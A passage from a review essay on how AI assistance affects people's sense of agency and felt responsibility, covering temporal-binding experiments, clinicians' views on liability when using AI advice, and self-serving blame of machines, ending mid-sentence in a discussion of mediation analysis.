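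The way people report the delay can also change the result. In *Method matters*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026) tested separate groups online with seven delays from 200 to 2,600 ms. Some people typed an estimate of the delay, and others reproduced it by pressing the space bar twice. Judgements differed between acting and watching at 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800 ms among those who typed, but only at 200 ms among those who reproduced the delay.

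In all these differences, people judged the delay to be longer when they had acted, which is the opposite of what was expected. Silver and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the condition where people only watched. The button on the screen went down instantly, whereas people who pressed a key may have timed the delay from the start of their movement. This could explain the reversal, but both methods used the same flawed condition and still gave different patterns. In a second experiment, some participants were told that the response to their key press came from an earlier participant, and the effect again depended on the method.

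The researchers excluded about a third of the people they recruited, so these patterns need replication. Even so, they are a reason to be cautious about online studies of assistance. For instance, the rise in binding with Bobby came from online experiments that used only one of the two methods.

### Binding and what people say

If binding and ratings both measure agency, we might expect people who score high on one to score high on the other. Dewey and Knoblich tested this with 78 people in Budapest. Participants pressed a key that produced a tone after 200, 400 or 1,200 ms, or listened to two tones from the computer, and then reproduced the delay. They also rated from 1 to 9 how confident they were that their key presses produced the tones.

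Binding was strong on average, but it barely predicted the ratings, with correlations of 0.17, 0.08 and 0.13 at the three delays, none of them significant. With 78 people, true correlations between 0.3 and 0.4 remain possible. Noise in the binding scores probably doesn't fully explain the weak correlations, because people's scores at different delays correlated with each other at 0.41 to 0.72. Binding also didn't reliably correlate with the tendency to hear self-produced tones as quieter, another proposed sign of agency.

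This result is limited evidence for two reasons. The key obviously produced the tones in this task, so the ratings may have reflected how cautiously people use a scale more than how they felt. Also, a weak correlation between people doesn't rule out a strong one within each person. Someone who usually gives long estimates and high ratings could give even longer estimates and lower ratings whenever a machine takes over, as participants in the autopilot study did.

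Caspar and colleagues offer another defence in their 2021 scanner study. Some experiments have found that binding correlates with ratings, and Caspar and colleagues suggest that the wording of the question matters. A person wobbling on an unfamiliar bicycle knows that she is making it move but feels little control. Binding might therefore follow ratings of control or responsibility rather than ratings of causation. But Gutzeit and colleagues did ask people how responsible they felt. Even the ten people with the lowest ratings for the random-looking change, who averaged 90% responsibility for the yellow one and 5% for the other, showed no significant difference in binding. Ten people are too few to settle the matter, but the main result from all 40 supports the same conclusion.

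Mariano and colleagues measured perceived delay and sense of agency after every trial, using a virtual light bulb that came on 200, 400 or 600 ms after a button press. Participants either pressed the button themselves or had an experimenter push their finger down. They then estimated the delay by choosing from five options and rated from 1 to 5 how far they had caused the bulb to light. The avatar's hands stayed still throughout for one group of 35 participants and copied the participants' own movements for another group of 35.

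Both groups gave much higher ratings when they pressed the button themselves. But with the still avatar, their own press produced no more binding than the pushed finger at 200 ms, and less at 400 and 600 ms. With the moving avatar, their own press produced more binding at 200 ms but less at 600 ms. Mariano and colleagues conclude that a responsive avatar supports the implicit sense of agency. An equally good explanation is that people felt in control with both avatars and binding didn't reflect it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because binding was its only evidence for an implicit sense of agency.

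Of the 12 correlations between binding and ratings, one was significant, for people's own presses at 200 ms with the moving avatar. Its p-value was 0.042 after correction for the six tests in that experiment. Correcting for all 12 would raise it to 0.084, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

### Which findings on assistance survive

No experiment has proved that binding is only a causal cue. The Düsseldorf results suggest that acting oneself adds something, and the Lyon results leave room for a small effect of intention. But researchers can't assume that a change of 20 or 30 ms reflects agency when changes in predictability, bodily movement and causal belief can also affect binding. If binding turns out to be only a causal cue, the findings on assistance divide as follows:

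| Situation | Still supported, by ratings | No longer supported |
|---|---|---|
| A machine takes over more steps | People report less control, or say they caused less | The immediate feeling of agency also weakens |
| Help improves the result | People sometimes report more control | Nothing, since the main evidence was ratings |
| A machine partner might step in | People report less control | Bobby strengthened an unreflective feeling of agency |
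| A machine acts by itself | Nothing, without ratings of agency over its actions | People feel vicarious agency over a robot or a self-moving button |
| People obey orders | They report less responsibility | Obeying feels more like being moved than like acting freely |
| People command others or instruct a computer | They report having caused or being responsible for the result | They lack a feeling of agency over it |
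| An AI advises drone operators | They report less responsibility | Morally difficult decisions bring more implicit agency |

Most of the evidence that doesn't rely on binding concerns judgements of agency and felt responsibility. These matter most for questions about blame and professional duty, so losing binding would weaken the case about responsibility less than the case about experience. The autopilot study is a mixed case because its participants rated how far they had caused the manoeuvre, and a causal belief may have shaped both their ratings and their time estimates. The falling ratings of control over the robot arm don't have this problem.

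A causal account would resolve some puzzles, such as why commanders accept responsibility but show no extra binding, because the two measures would be about different things. It would not explain the result with Bobby, however. A partner that might have stopped the circle is a rival cause, which gives no obvious reason for binding to increase.

To decide the matter, an experiment has to change felt control while holding causal belief constant. Participants could press one of two keys at the end of a countdown, and a different tone would follow each key. They would choose the key in some blocks, and a program would choose it in others. After some trials, they would rate how much control they had over the tone and how sure they were that their press had caused it. If choosing the key made them surer that they had caused the tone, the researchers could make the tone follow the press more reliably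 in the program's blocks until the ratings of causation matched. In further blocks, a device could push the participant's finger down at the end of the same countdown, as a predictable passive baseline.

If binding measures agency, it should be stronger when people choose, even though they are equally sure they caused the tone. If it follows causal belief, it should be equal in the matched blocks and weaken when the tone becomes less reliable. If neither choice nor reliability affects binding, people may be grouping a press with whatever comes next. The researchers would need about 90 people for each method of measuring binding, roughly twice as many as in either Lyon experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 standard deviations.

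## Do clinicians and other professionals feel less responsible when they use AI advice?

Most doctors who talk to researchers about AI say that they remain responsible for their decisions. But few studies compare how responsible doctors feel with and without AI, so these statements don't show whether AI advice makes them feel less responsible. Their answers also depend on which kind of responsibility they are asked about. After the missed tumour, the radiologist might think that the software company should pay, expect the patient to sue her instead, and feel that she let the patient down. Researchers have mostly asked who should pay or who would be sued, and neither question measures felt responsibility.

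### Surveys and ratings

In *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence*, 204 oncologists said who should be responsible for medico-legal problems with AI, and could name more than one party. Most named AI developers (91%), while fewer than half named physicians (47%) or hospitals (43%). *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites earlier surveys in which physicians also tended to assign liability to developers and institutions.

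These are opinions about how the law should divide liability for a mistake. An oncologist could believe that the developer should pay for a wrong dose and still feel responsible for having prescribed it. In the same survey, 156 of the oncologists agreed that they should protect patients from biased AI, but only 57 were confident that they could judge how representative a model's data were. At least 99 of them therefore accepted a duty that they weren't confident they could carry out.

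Many doctors are unsure of their legal responsibility when they use AI. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) cites an Alan Turing Institute survey in which only 30% of clinicians clearly understood who was responsible if a decision made with AI turned out to be wrong. The General Medical Council's *Understanding doctors’ experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK* reports interviews with 17 doctors from a Turing Institute survey, who seemed much surer. They recognised that they were responsible for every decision that AI informed. But all except one still used AI, and few doctors would want to tell the regulator that investigates them that they felt less responsible for their patients.

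In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026), 68 clinicians in Germany each read one of three invented cases. The AI system either recommended an intensive-care treatment that went against the guidelines, disagreed with an emergency team that had to decide quickly, or proposed an unusual treatment to a cancer patient. The clinicians then rated statements about the decision from 1 to 5. Responsibility ratings averaged 4.33, well above the 3.22 for trust, and did not differ reliably between the cases.

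All three stories involved AI, so the high average can't show whether AI had lowered it. The clinicians were also judging a decision in a story, which they hadn't made themselves. A further problem is that the three responsibility statements don't seem to measure the same thing. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well answers to related statements agree, was only 0.35. For three statements with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ between them, alpha is approximately

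$$\alpha = \frac{3\bar{r}}{1 + 2\bar{r}},$$

so the average correlation was only about 0.15. Clinicians who agreed strongly with one statement were hardly more likely than the others to agree with the next.

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had 96 physicians make real diagnostic choices about ten written cases each. The physicians saw advice from GPT-5.2 after giving a first opinion. The researchers told one group that they bore full responsibility and a second that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third group received reminders about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, and a control group received no such instructions.

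This experiment varied how much responsibility physicians were told they had, but Liu and Wu acknowledge that they didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt. The nearest measure is how much credit physicians claimed for the diagnoses. Those who shared responsibility or received reminders claimed less. They also changed their diagnoses more often after seeing the advice, so their lower claims may accurately reflect how much the AI contributed.

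Interviews can show whether doctors reject responsibility altogether, but they easily miss a partial loss. The cadets in the drone simulation rated their felt responsibility modestly lower when a program recommended an action. A doctor whose felt responsibility fell by the same amount would still tell an interviewer that she was responsible.

### What doctors say in interviews

The most recent interviews, in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026), were held between March and June 2026 with 17 trainee doctors in German general practice who already used language models. Most used ChatGPT or the AI built into Amboss, a medical reference service, to suggest diagnoses or check doses. They were asked about their experience with the models, diagnostic uncertainty and ethics. Fourteen said that the decision stayed with the doctor. Eleven worried that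 relying on the models could weaken doctors' independent or critical thinking, but that is a concern about skill and doesn't show that anyone felt less responsible.

Nine of the trainees used a model to confirm what they already thought. One explained that a hospital doctor can call a senior physician, while a doctor alone in a practice is more inclined to ask AI. Nine warned of false security, and three admitted that a model had strongly influenced them or come close to it. These trainees may feel less alone with a decision, which could make it feel less like their own, or could just make them more confident in a decision they still regard as theirs.

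Radiologists are more divided. In *From resistance to reliance* (2026), nine of 18 were willing to take full responsibility for AI-related errors, four were uncertain, and four thought developers or producers should be accountable, particularly if the AI worked without supervision. A participant in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026), an interview study in cancer care, said an error was "always on the radiologist, not on the AI".

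Physicians in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) also said they remained accountable, even though they didn't fully control how the systems worked. The researchers concede that how they asked about responsibility may have encouraged this answer. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025), most participants thought clinicians should ultimately be responsible for patients, but one doctor who signed treatment orders wondered how much of the blame for bad advice belonged to the developers.

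Doctors who expect AI to weaken the feeling of responsibility often expect this to happen to other doctors. In *Exploring doctors’ perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer* (2025), most doctors agreed that responsibility stayed with them and their team, but there was concern that future doctors might feel less responsible. Some of the German trainees also thought that AI could more easily influence younger or less experienced colleagues. They may be right, but doctors may also find it easier to describe a loss of responsibility in others than to admit it in themselves.

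Lawton and colleagues combined interviews with mock consultations. Each of 21 clinicians from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) held three consultations with actors, in which they had to decide whether to start a patient on insulin or whether to advise a caesarean section. In most consultations, the patient's record included what looked like an AI tool, but the researchers had written its output beforehand. Depending on the version, the tool gave only relevant information, recommended a treatment, or had already talked to the patient. Some of its recommendations went against clinical guidance.

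All 21 clinicians said that they would be liable if a patient came to harm. One of them could imagine an exception, in which the AI read the notes, made the decision and dealt with the patient without any clinician. In one version of the tool, the AI had already agreed on a decision with the patient, and the clinician only had to approve it. Every clinician who used this version asked to see the patient instead.

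This agreement is limited evidence of how responsible the clinicians felt, because they were asked about liability, and Lawton and colleagues confirm that they answered correctly. A clinician who knows the law would say "me" whether or not she felt responsible. Other clinicians read transcripts of the consultations and were asked where responsibility would lie if the patient came to harm. They named the clinician in only 30 of 67 answers. Some of the rest named the hospital or said that it would depend on the circumstances.

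### The liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, argue that doctors could draw legal liability away from everyone else involved in an AI system, as a heat sink draws heat away from a computer's processor. Lawton is head of clinical AI at a hospital trust, and his declaration of interests lists him as "a potential liability sink". The idea is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but the argument depends on the details of English law.

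Suppose a program recommends insulin for a patient. NHS guidance requires a health professional to make the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it. The doctor can't see how the program reached its recommendation and may not know that the program is less accurate for patients from some ethnic groups. If she follows the recommendation and it harms the patient, the patient has to choose whom to sue.

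Suing the developer is difficult. The patient has to find and prove a defect in an opaque system, which takes expensive expertise. The relevant law dates from 1987 and doesn't seem to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. Liability also depends on the product's condition when the company supplied it, so a fault introduced by a later update may not count. The developer also has a defence if its product reflected the state of the art.

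A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence than one against the developer. Her employer normally pays, but only because the court has found her at fault, and she is left mainly with that finding, the stress and any damage to her career. She can try to recover part of the cost from the developer, but she would then have to prove that the developer is liable, and the contract may rule out such a claim.

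The argument is about who faces a patient's legal claim, and Lawton and colleagues don't count actual cases. It could be correct whether a doctor who loses such a case feels deeply responsible or feels that she took the blame for somebody else's program. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians often feel responsible for harm even when the organisation caused it, and that some become depressed or anxious afterwards. They expect this to be worse when AI is involved, because a doctor can't learn much from an error that nobody can explain.

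Some professionals mention a fear of liability in interviews, though sometimes only a few do. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), three of 20 professionals worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI recommendation. Two others thought AI could help them by documenting the reasons for a decision. One general practitioner (GP) said he would be comfortable only if the technology company accepted liability for its mistakes. GPs who wrote comments in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* (2025) also asked who would take the blame.

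Organisations that represent doctors or patients have written about this issue. Nazem (2026), in *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, cites research by MDDUS, a British body that defends doctors, showing concern that clinicians will have to answer for errors in AI output. Patient Safety Learning's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) argues for changing the law. Both publications argue for a policy and are weak evidence about how responsible doctors feel.

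Research reviewed by Mansi and Riedl (2025) in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* shows that physicians also misjudge their legal risk and that policy changes do little to alter their perception of it. If that is right, a law that made developers pay could leave doctors almost as worried as before.

### Following the advice or overriding it

Mansi and Riedl interviewed ten physicians about a mock-up of an AI system that recommended drug doses. They asked general questions about confidence and mistakes, so that any mention of legal matters would come from the physicians. Most said they would disregard the AI completely if it disagreed with them, because it might expose them to additional liability. But one was uneasy about rejecting a recommendation, because the system would record the rejection and a lawyer could later demand the reasons.

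A physician can therefore feel exposed both when she follows bad advice, because she has given up her own judgement, and when she rejects good advice, because she has ignored a warning. Lawton and colleagues think that rejecting the advice is particularly risky, because a lawyer would ask about it first in court. But an obstetrics doctor in their study was more worried about following it. The tool had recommended a vaginal birth for a patient whose scar ruled one out. The doctor imagined a panel of experts concluding that the tool had misled her, and said that it would be her fault.

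Physicians judging a colleague seem to care most about whether the AI's advice was standard. In *AI and Increased Medical Liability?* (Tacconelli, 2023), 198 German physicians read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and whose patient then came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, they considered it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. When it had recommended something unusual, their ratings did not differ between accepting and rejecting. These ratings don't measure how the doctor would have felt, but they matter to real doctors because German courts rely on medical experts to assess such cases.

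The direction of the error probably matters too. The radiologist and her program can go wrong in four ways:

| Program's mark | She follows it | She overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | A healthy patient has a needless biopsy | A tumour goes untreated after she dismissed a warning |
| Clear | A tumour goes untreated, and the program missed it too | A healthy patient has a needless biopsy |

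Doctors mostly describe fears of being blamed for not acting on a program's advice. Clinicians in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* (2022) feared being sued for ignoring a program's warning or reacting too slowly. One of the British GPs expected lawsuits for "not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". Trusting the program can also feel risky. A psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that a colleague who left the judgement to a machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide.

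These examples come largely from suicide prevention, where missing a danger is far worse than worrying about a safe patient. Surgeons might be more afraid of operating needlessly. None of these studies had doctors rate how responsible they felt in all four situations, so the evidence supports a difference in fear more than one in felt responsibility.

One clinician thought that being the only person with access to a suicide prediction program's warnings would be "a major liability", but that the liability would be smaller if a whole care team had access. This resembles diffusion of responsibility, except that the program creates the liability and human colleagues share it. An AI that issues warnings might therefore make a doctor feel more exposed to liability than she would without it.

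### A sense of duty or a loss of control

When doctors insist that they are responsible, their professional duty may be keeping that feeling strong even when a machine does much of the work. Or they may be stating the duty while feeling less in control of the decision, and perhaps less responsible than they say.

How doctors use AI advice somewhat supports the idea that they feel their duty strongly. Nine of the ten physicians in Mansi and Riedl's study said they would start with the patient's details and look at the AI's recommendation last. Many of the German trainees also formed their own opinion before asking a model. In the mock consultations, nobody was willing to sign off the AI's decision without seeing the patient. But doctors who only feared a lawsuit would also have good reason to do all of this.

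The best evidence for a loss of control comes from one diabetes doctor in the mock consultations. This doctor claimed to be "wholly liable" for the outcome, but described acting as a "vessel" for the tool's facts in two consultations and feeling "freedom" in the one without it. In one of the two consultations with the tool, it gave only information and no recommendation, so even information alone seems to have made the doctor feel less in charge. Other clinicians second-guessed themselves when the tool disagreed with them, and one felt guilty for perhaps not knowing enough.

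Some clinicians hand over control deliberately. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes three who either relied completely on an AI's treatment recommendation or made the decision alone. They let the AI decide in three of their nine decisions, mainly when they were unsure, and took back control when they were confident. Their behaviour doesn't show how responsible they felt for those three decisions.

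The two explanations are partly compatible. A doctor can lose some control and still feel just as responsible, because her duty to the patient doesn't depend on how she reached the decision. The explanations differ on whether felt responsibility falls along with control. The cadets' results suggest that it might fall somewhat, even in a profession that trains people to take responsibility, and a modest fall would fit everything doctors have told interviewers. But this is a guess based on a different profession, and the cadets were still students.

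The mock consultations come close to a proper test, because some of them took place without AI. Researchers could repeat them and have the clinicians rate, after each patient, how much control they had and how responsible they felt. Half of the ratings would be anonymous, and a supervisor would read the rest. If duty keeps clinicians feeling responsible, their control ratings should fall with AI while their responsibility ratings stay high, whether or not a supervisor reads them. If clinicians are mainly stating their duty rather than what they feel, only the anonymous responsibility ratings should fall. About 34 clinicians would give an 80% chance of detecting a within-person difference of half a standard deviation.

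The researchers could also tell some clinicians that the developer would pay for any claim and that nobody would hold a wrong decision against them. If those clinicians then felt less responsible, fear of liability must have contributed to the feeling. A study of real mistakes would be harder to arrange but more convincing. It could compare how guilty doctors report feeling after similar errors made with and without AI, because guilt over harming a patient is harder to report by rote than a rule about who makes the final decision.

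Doctors are also an unusual group, so extending their answers to judges, caseworkers or auditors would be guesswork. An auditor can be sued over a signed opinion, much as a doctor can over a treatment. Judges in many countries can't be sued over their rulings, so a judge who felt fully responsible for a sentence that followed an algorithm's advice would be good evidence that the feeling doesn't depend on fear of liability. The argument in *Check the box!* is about recruiters' professional duties, not how responsible they feel.

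In the cheese-factory study by Douer and colleagues, the control-room operator largely excused a fellow operator who had obeyed a false alert. This was one person's opinion of somebody else, but it is very different from what most doctors say about themselves. Operators may have a weaker sense of duty than doctors, or this one may have known how rarely the alerts were wrong.

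## Do people credit themselves for success and blame the AI for failure?

The control-room operator at the cheese factory was judging a failure, and people often explain failures differently from successes. Self-serving attribution means taking credit for success and blaming failure on someone or something else. For example, a student might attribute passing an exam to ability but blame failing one on an unfair test.

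If people deny responsibility only for failures, a low rating of responsibility may be an excuse rather than a report of what they felt. A radiologist who blames her program for a missed tumour might have claimed full credit for finding one with the same program. Researchers who ask only about mistakes can't tell whether a low rating is an excuse.

People can show a self-serving pattern without making excuses if they honestly overestimate their own ability. Suppose a mistake by either a radiologist or her AI program makes a report wrong, and she believes that she errs on 2% of scans and the program on 6%. When a report turns out to be wrong, she should think the program three times as likely to have caused it. If she really errs on 6% of scans too, her honest mistake about her own accuracy leads her to blame the program too often.

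Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, found signs of this kind of mistake in a game without any AI. Participants had 800 ms to hit a cartoon mole on a touchscreen. During some stretches they succeeded if they hit close enough to the mole's centre, and during others the feedback was random. They didn't know which rule applied, and after every hit they judged whether the feedback reflected skill or chance. The 51 people in the analysis chose skill more often after a success than after a failure.

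A small difference would have been reasonable, because success was slightly more common under the skill rule (56% against 50%). Someone who started out undecided and knew only these rates should have put the chance of skill at 53% after a success and 47% after a failure. To explain the rest of the difference, Okamoto and colleagues fitted a model in which participants expect to succeed whenever they hit within a certain distance of the centre. If they set this distance too wide, they expect success from hits that aren't good enough, and blame chance when those hits fail. The model also allowed participants to react differently to good and bad feedback. Both the misjudged distance and the different reactions to feedback contributed. Participants were also overconfident when they blamed chance, which suggests that they believed it.

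### Computers and office assistants

In *Are Computers Scapegoats*, Moon and Nass (1998) studied when people blame a computer for a bad result and credit it with a good one. They divided 80 people into eight groups, varying whether the computer's "personality" resembled the participant's, how much control the participant had, and whether the result was good or bad. People with a dissimilar computer were more likely to blame it for failure and take the credit for success. People with a similar computer were more likely to share the blame and the credit. *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human* (2026) cites a 2003 paper by Moon in which self-disclosure also affected the strength of this self-serving bias.

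Control had a different effect. Participants who had more of it took more credit for good results and more blame for bad ones. That isn't self-serving, since people with more influence should take more of both. Each group had only ten people, though, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

Serenko and Cocosila (2004), in *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users*, studied the animated assistants in Microsoft Office, which helped users search the help menu and also popped up with unrequested tips. They gave 30 people four short stories in which an assistant succeeded or failed at one of these jobs. They concluded that people blame themselves when a search fails but blame the assistant for a bad tip. The data don't establish this, because neither comparison between success and failure came close to significance (t = 1.10 and 0.72). It is still plausible,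 since the user starts the search and the assistant starts the tip. When participants explained the successful search, 37% of their answers credited the assistant and 48% credited some ability of the user's.

Serenko (2007) studied 202 Office users in *Are interface agents scapegoats?* and again found that they didn't consistently credit themselves for success and blame the assistant for failure. The more autonomous the assistant was, the more blame it got for failure and the more credit it got for success. As with control in Moon and Nass's experiment, whoever had more influence got more of both the blame and the credit, so people seem to have been estimating who did what more than making excuses.

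### Working with an app or an AI model

Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, had 31 students hunt for three hidden treasures using a phone app that they had been encouraged to see as a teammate. The researchers then told each student, at random, that they ranked either 1st or 68th out of 74, so winners and losers didn't differ systematically in how well they or the app had done. The winners did not report significantly more control over the game than the losers, though the difference was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.06).

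Less sociable students did report more control after winning. But they were also less inclined to say the app had acted deliberately after a loss than after a win, which is hard to reconcile with blaming it for the loss. The sample of 31 people is too small to draw firm conclusions from either result.

People seem to take most of the blame themselves when they use generative AI. In *My Fault, Not AI's Fault*, Du, Lins and colleagues (2024) compared successes and failures in an experiment with 466 participants. Participants held mainly themselves accountable in both cases and gave smaller shares to others. They didn't shift most of the blame, but they may still have taken more credit than blame. For example, someone who takes 80% of the credit and 55% of the blame is still mainly accountable both times. The experiment also asked about accountability, not felt responsibility.

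*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes earlier work in which people tended to share responsibility for good outcomes but blame a single party for bad ones, sometimes the human and sometimes the AI.

The clearest reversal comes from Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. They ran four experiments, with about 1,800 people in total, on an imagined bank team that processes loans. The team consisted of either two people or one person and an AI system. Participants read that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending more than customers could repay, but not which member had made it. They then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100. In three of the experiments, some or all participants imagined being on the team themselves:

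| Experiment | Whose share | With a human colleague | With an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Participant's own | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Third | Participant's own | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Fourth | Participant's own | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| Fourth | Another employee's | 55.1 | 64.1 |

People took 7 to 10 points more responsibility when their partner was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. They argue that people see an AI as working within limits that others set, so the human seems to be the one who could have chosen differently. In the second experiment, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the human's share rose. But participants rated autonomy just after dividing the responsibility, using similar scales for the same two parties, so they may have chosen ratings to match their earlier answers.

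Nyilasy and colleagues also conclude that the effect is strong enough to override self-serving bias. The fourth experiment suggests instead that the effect and the bias add together. Participants gave themselves less responsibility than they gave another employee in the same position, by 9.8 points with a human colleague and 8.5 points with an AI. These gaps are similar, but with roughly 150 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of several points between them.

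Dong and Bocian (2023) report in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* that people attributed moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. Even if people blame an AI less than they would blame a colleague, they can still blame it more for their own wrongdoing than for someone else's.

Participants in Nyilasy's experiments only imagined the mistake, and accepting blame for an imaginary loan has no real consequences. The experiments also had no success condition, so we don't know whether the same people would have claimed more credit when working with an AI. If they had, the higher blame ratings would reflect a belief that humans are in charge of the team and responsible for both its successes and its failures.

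### What changes the division of blame

Who has control matters most consistently, but the effect of how human a machine seems is less clear. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the consulting firm BCG gave more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals the same error-filled document, attributed to a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee". People who thought it came from the AI employee reported less accountability, blamed the AI and caught fewer errors. A name and a job title may make an AI seem more autonomous, in which case the result fits Nyilasy's explanation. However, these professionals were reviewing someone else's work, and they too were judging only a failure.

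Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024), in *What to Blame?*, also found more bias when the other party was human. According to *New study shows how we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024), a press release from the University of Portsmouth, 426 students took a quiz and received feedback on their team's combined performance. Those with a human teammate gave more weight to good news than to bad news when judging themselves, while those with a "virtual robot" weighed both about equally. One of the researchers suggests that working with an AI tool makes people less overconfident. But the paper's abstract describes what replaced the human teammate as a random factor, which is very different from a program that gives advice.

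The students with human teammates didn't blame them. They became too optimistic about both their teammates and themselves, so they were reluctant to switch teammates. People can evidently protect their self-image without blaming anyone else.

Moon and Nass found that a computer with a personality like the user's reduced the bias. This seems to show the opposite, but resembling the user is different from resembling people in general. People may be more willing to hold a human-like machine responsible, yet treat one like themselves more generously, as they might a friend.

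There is little evidence on how experience and trust affect credit and blame. In Serenko and Cocosila's study, people who had been in a similar situation with an Office assistant were more inclined both to credit it and to blame it, but there were only about 15 of them. In Nyilasy's first experiment, participants who rated the team's performance higher took more responsibility for its mistake, by almost 6 points for each point on the performance scale. This may be because people who trust their AI partner have less reason to suspect it.

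An audience could push the ratings either way. Jia and colleagues cite research in which self-serving bias was stronger when others were watching. But Serenko and Cocosila point out that blaming others can make a bad impression, especially if the person had a lot of power over the result. A manager who blames the chatbot in front of her board may look worse than one who admits she should have checked. So when others are watching, people may blame themselves to look better, just as they may make excuses.

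### Bad outcomes and binding

*It's Not My Fault* reports an experiment in which actions led to monetary gains, losses or neither. Temporal binding was weaker for losses than for gains or neutral outcomes, which did not differ from each other. Binding is harder to fake than a rating, so this result suggests that people may disown failures partly because they feel less agency over them.

Yoshie and Haggard (2013) used sounds instead of money. Participants pressed a key and heard a positive or negative human vocalisation, such as laughter or a sound of disgust, or a neutral sound. Binding was weaker with negative sounds than with the others, and slightly stronger with positive ones.

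A later experiment, reported in *Effects of emotional valence on sense of agency require a predictive model*, tested whether people distance themselves from a bad sound after hearing it. Binding was weaker for negative than for positive sounds only when participants could predict which kind was coming. If people distanced themselves afterwards, binding should also have been weaker for negative sounds they couldn't predict, so this result counts against that explanation. It suggests that people feel less agency over an action when they expect it to end badly.

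Other results are hard to reconcile with this. In *Emotional valence, sense of agency and responsibility* (2016), good outcomes strengthened the part of binding that arises after the event, but only when both the outcome and its pleasantness were unexpected. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation*, a review, lists six papers in which negative outcomes reduced binding and five that found no effect of valence. Counting papers is a crude test because small experiments often miss real effects, but an effect this inconsistent is either small or depends on conditions nobody has identified.

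Mood may also matter. The experiment in *I just lost it! Fear and anger reduce the sense of agency* made people afraid or angry, and both states reduced binding even though the outcomes weren't emotional. A radiologist who dreads missing another tumour might therefore feel less agency over every scan she reads that day, including the ones she gets right.

None of these experiments gave participants a machine to blame. If binding measures agency, they show at most that failure can weaken the feeling of agency when a person acts alone.

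### Telling an excuse from an experience

To separate motive from experience, a study first has to compare success and failure when the person's causal share is the same. Players could steer a cursor with an AI that always supplies half of the movement, and the computer could decide at random whether a borderline run counts as a success. Observers would watch the same runs and rate the player's responsibility. The self-serving part is then the player's gap between success and failure, minus the observers' gap:

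$$B = (P_{\text{success}} - P_{\text{failure}}) - (O_{\text{success}} - O_{\text{failure}}).$$

For example, if players rate themselves 70 after success and 50 after failure, and observers rate them 64 and 56, then $B$ is (70 − 50) − (64 − 56) = 20 − 8 = 12 points. The observers' 8-point difference is what anyone might infer from the result, as people infer control from success, and the other 12 points of the players' difference come from being the player.

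Some players might not believe what they report. If $B$ shrinks when ratings are anonymous, part of it came from players trying to look good. Researchers could also pay players for accurately estimating how much of the movement the AI supplied. If payment made the estimates after failure match those after success, players must have known more than they first admitted. Researchers can't do the same for felt responsibility, because there is no correct answer to reward. But if a player accurately reports that the AI supplied half of the movement in both a success and a failure, and still feels less responsible for the failure, she isn't misjudging the AI's contribution.

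The players should also rate their control twice, before and after they learn the result. When chance decides the result, the first ratings can't differ systematically between successes and failures, so any gap in the second ratings must come from players reinterpreting the run. In ordinary runs, bad steering can cause failure, so players might give lower ratings even before they know they have failed. In that case, they would have noticed losing control during the run, since they could hardly be making excuses for a failure they didn't yet know about.

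## Does feeling less responsible make people more careless or harmful?

If a radiologist blames her program for a missed tumour, this harms patients only if it changes what she does next, for example if she checks the next scan less carefully because its result no longer feels like hers. Many warnings about AI assistance assume that it makes people feel less responsible, and that feeling less responsible makes them careless, selfish or too ready to obey.

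There is fair evidence that people feel less responsible when they act with AI assistance. In Salatino's 2025 drone experiment, for instance, cadets reported less responsibility with an AI adviser than without one. Other experiments show that people sometimes behave worse with a machine's help. But together these findings don't show that people behave worse because they feel less responsible.

### Why evidence for both ends leaves the middle open

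Suppose a hospital introduces a program that detects tumours, and its radiologists then report feeling less responsible and miss more of the tumours the program overlooks. They may be missing more because they feel less responsible, or they may have come to trust the program, which would give them a reason both to check less and to see the results as the program's work. If trust is the cause, making them feel responsible again would do little for patients. Both explanations also fit the BCG experiment, in which professionals who thought a document came from an AI "employee" reported less accountability and caught fewer errors.

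Psychologists often try to settle such questions with mediation analysis. Let $A$ be 1 for people with assistance and 0 for people without it, $R$ their rating of felt responsibility, and $C$ the number of careless errors they make. The analysis fits two equations:

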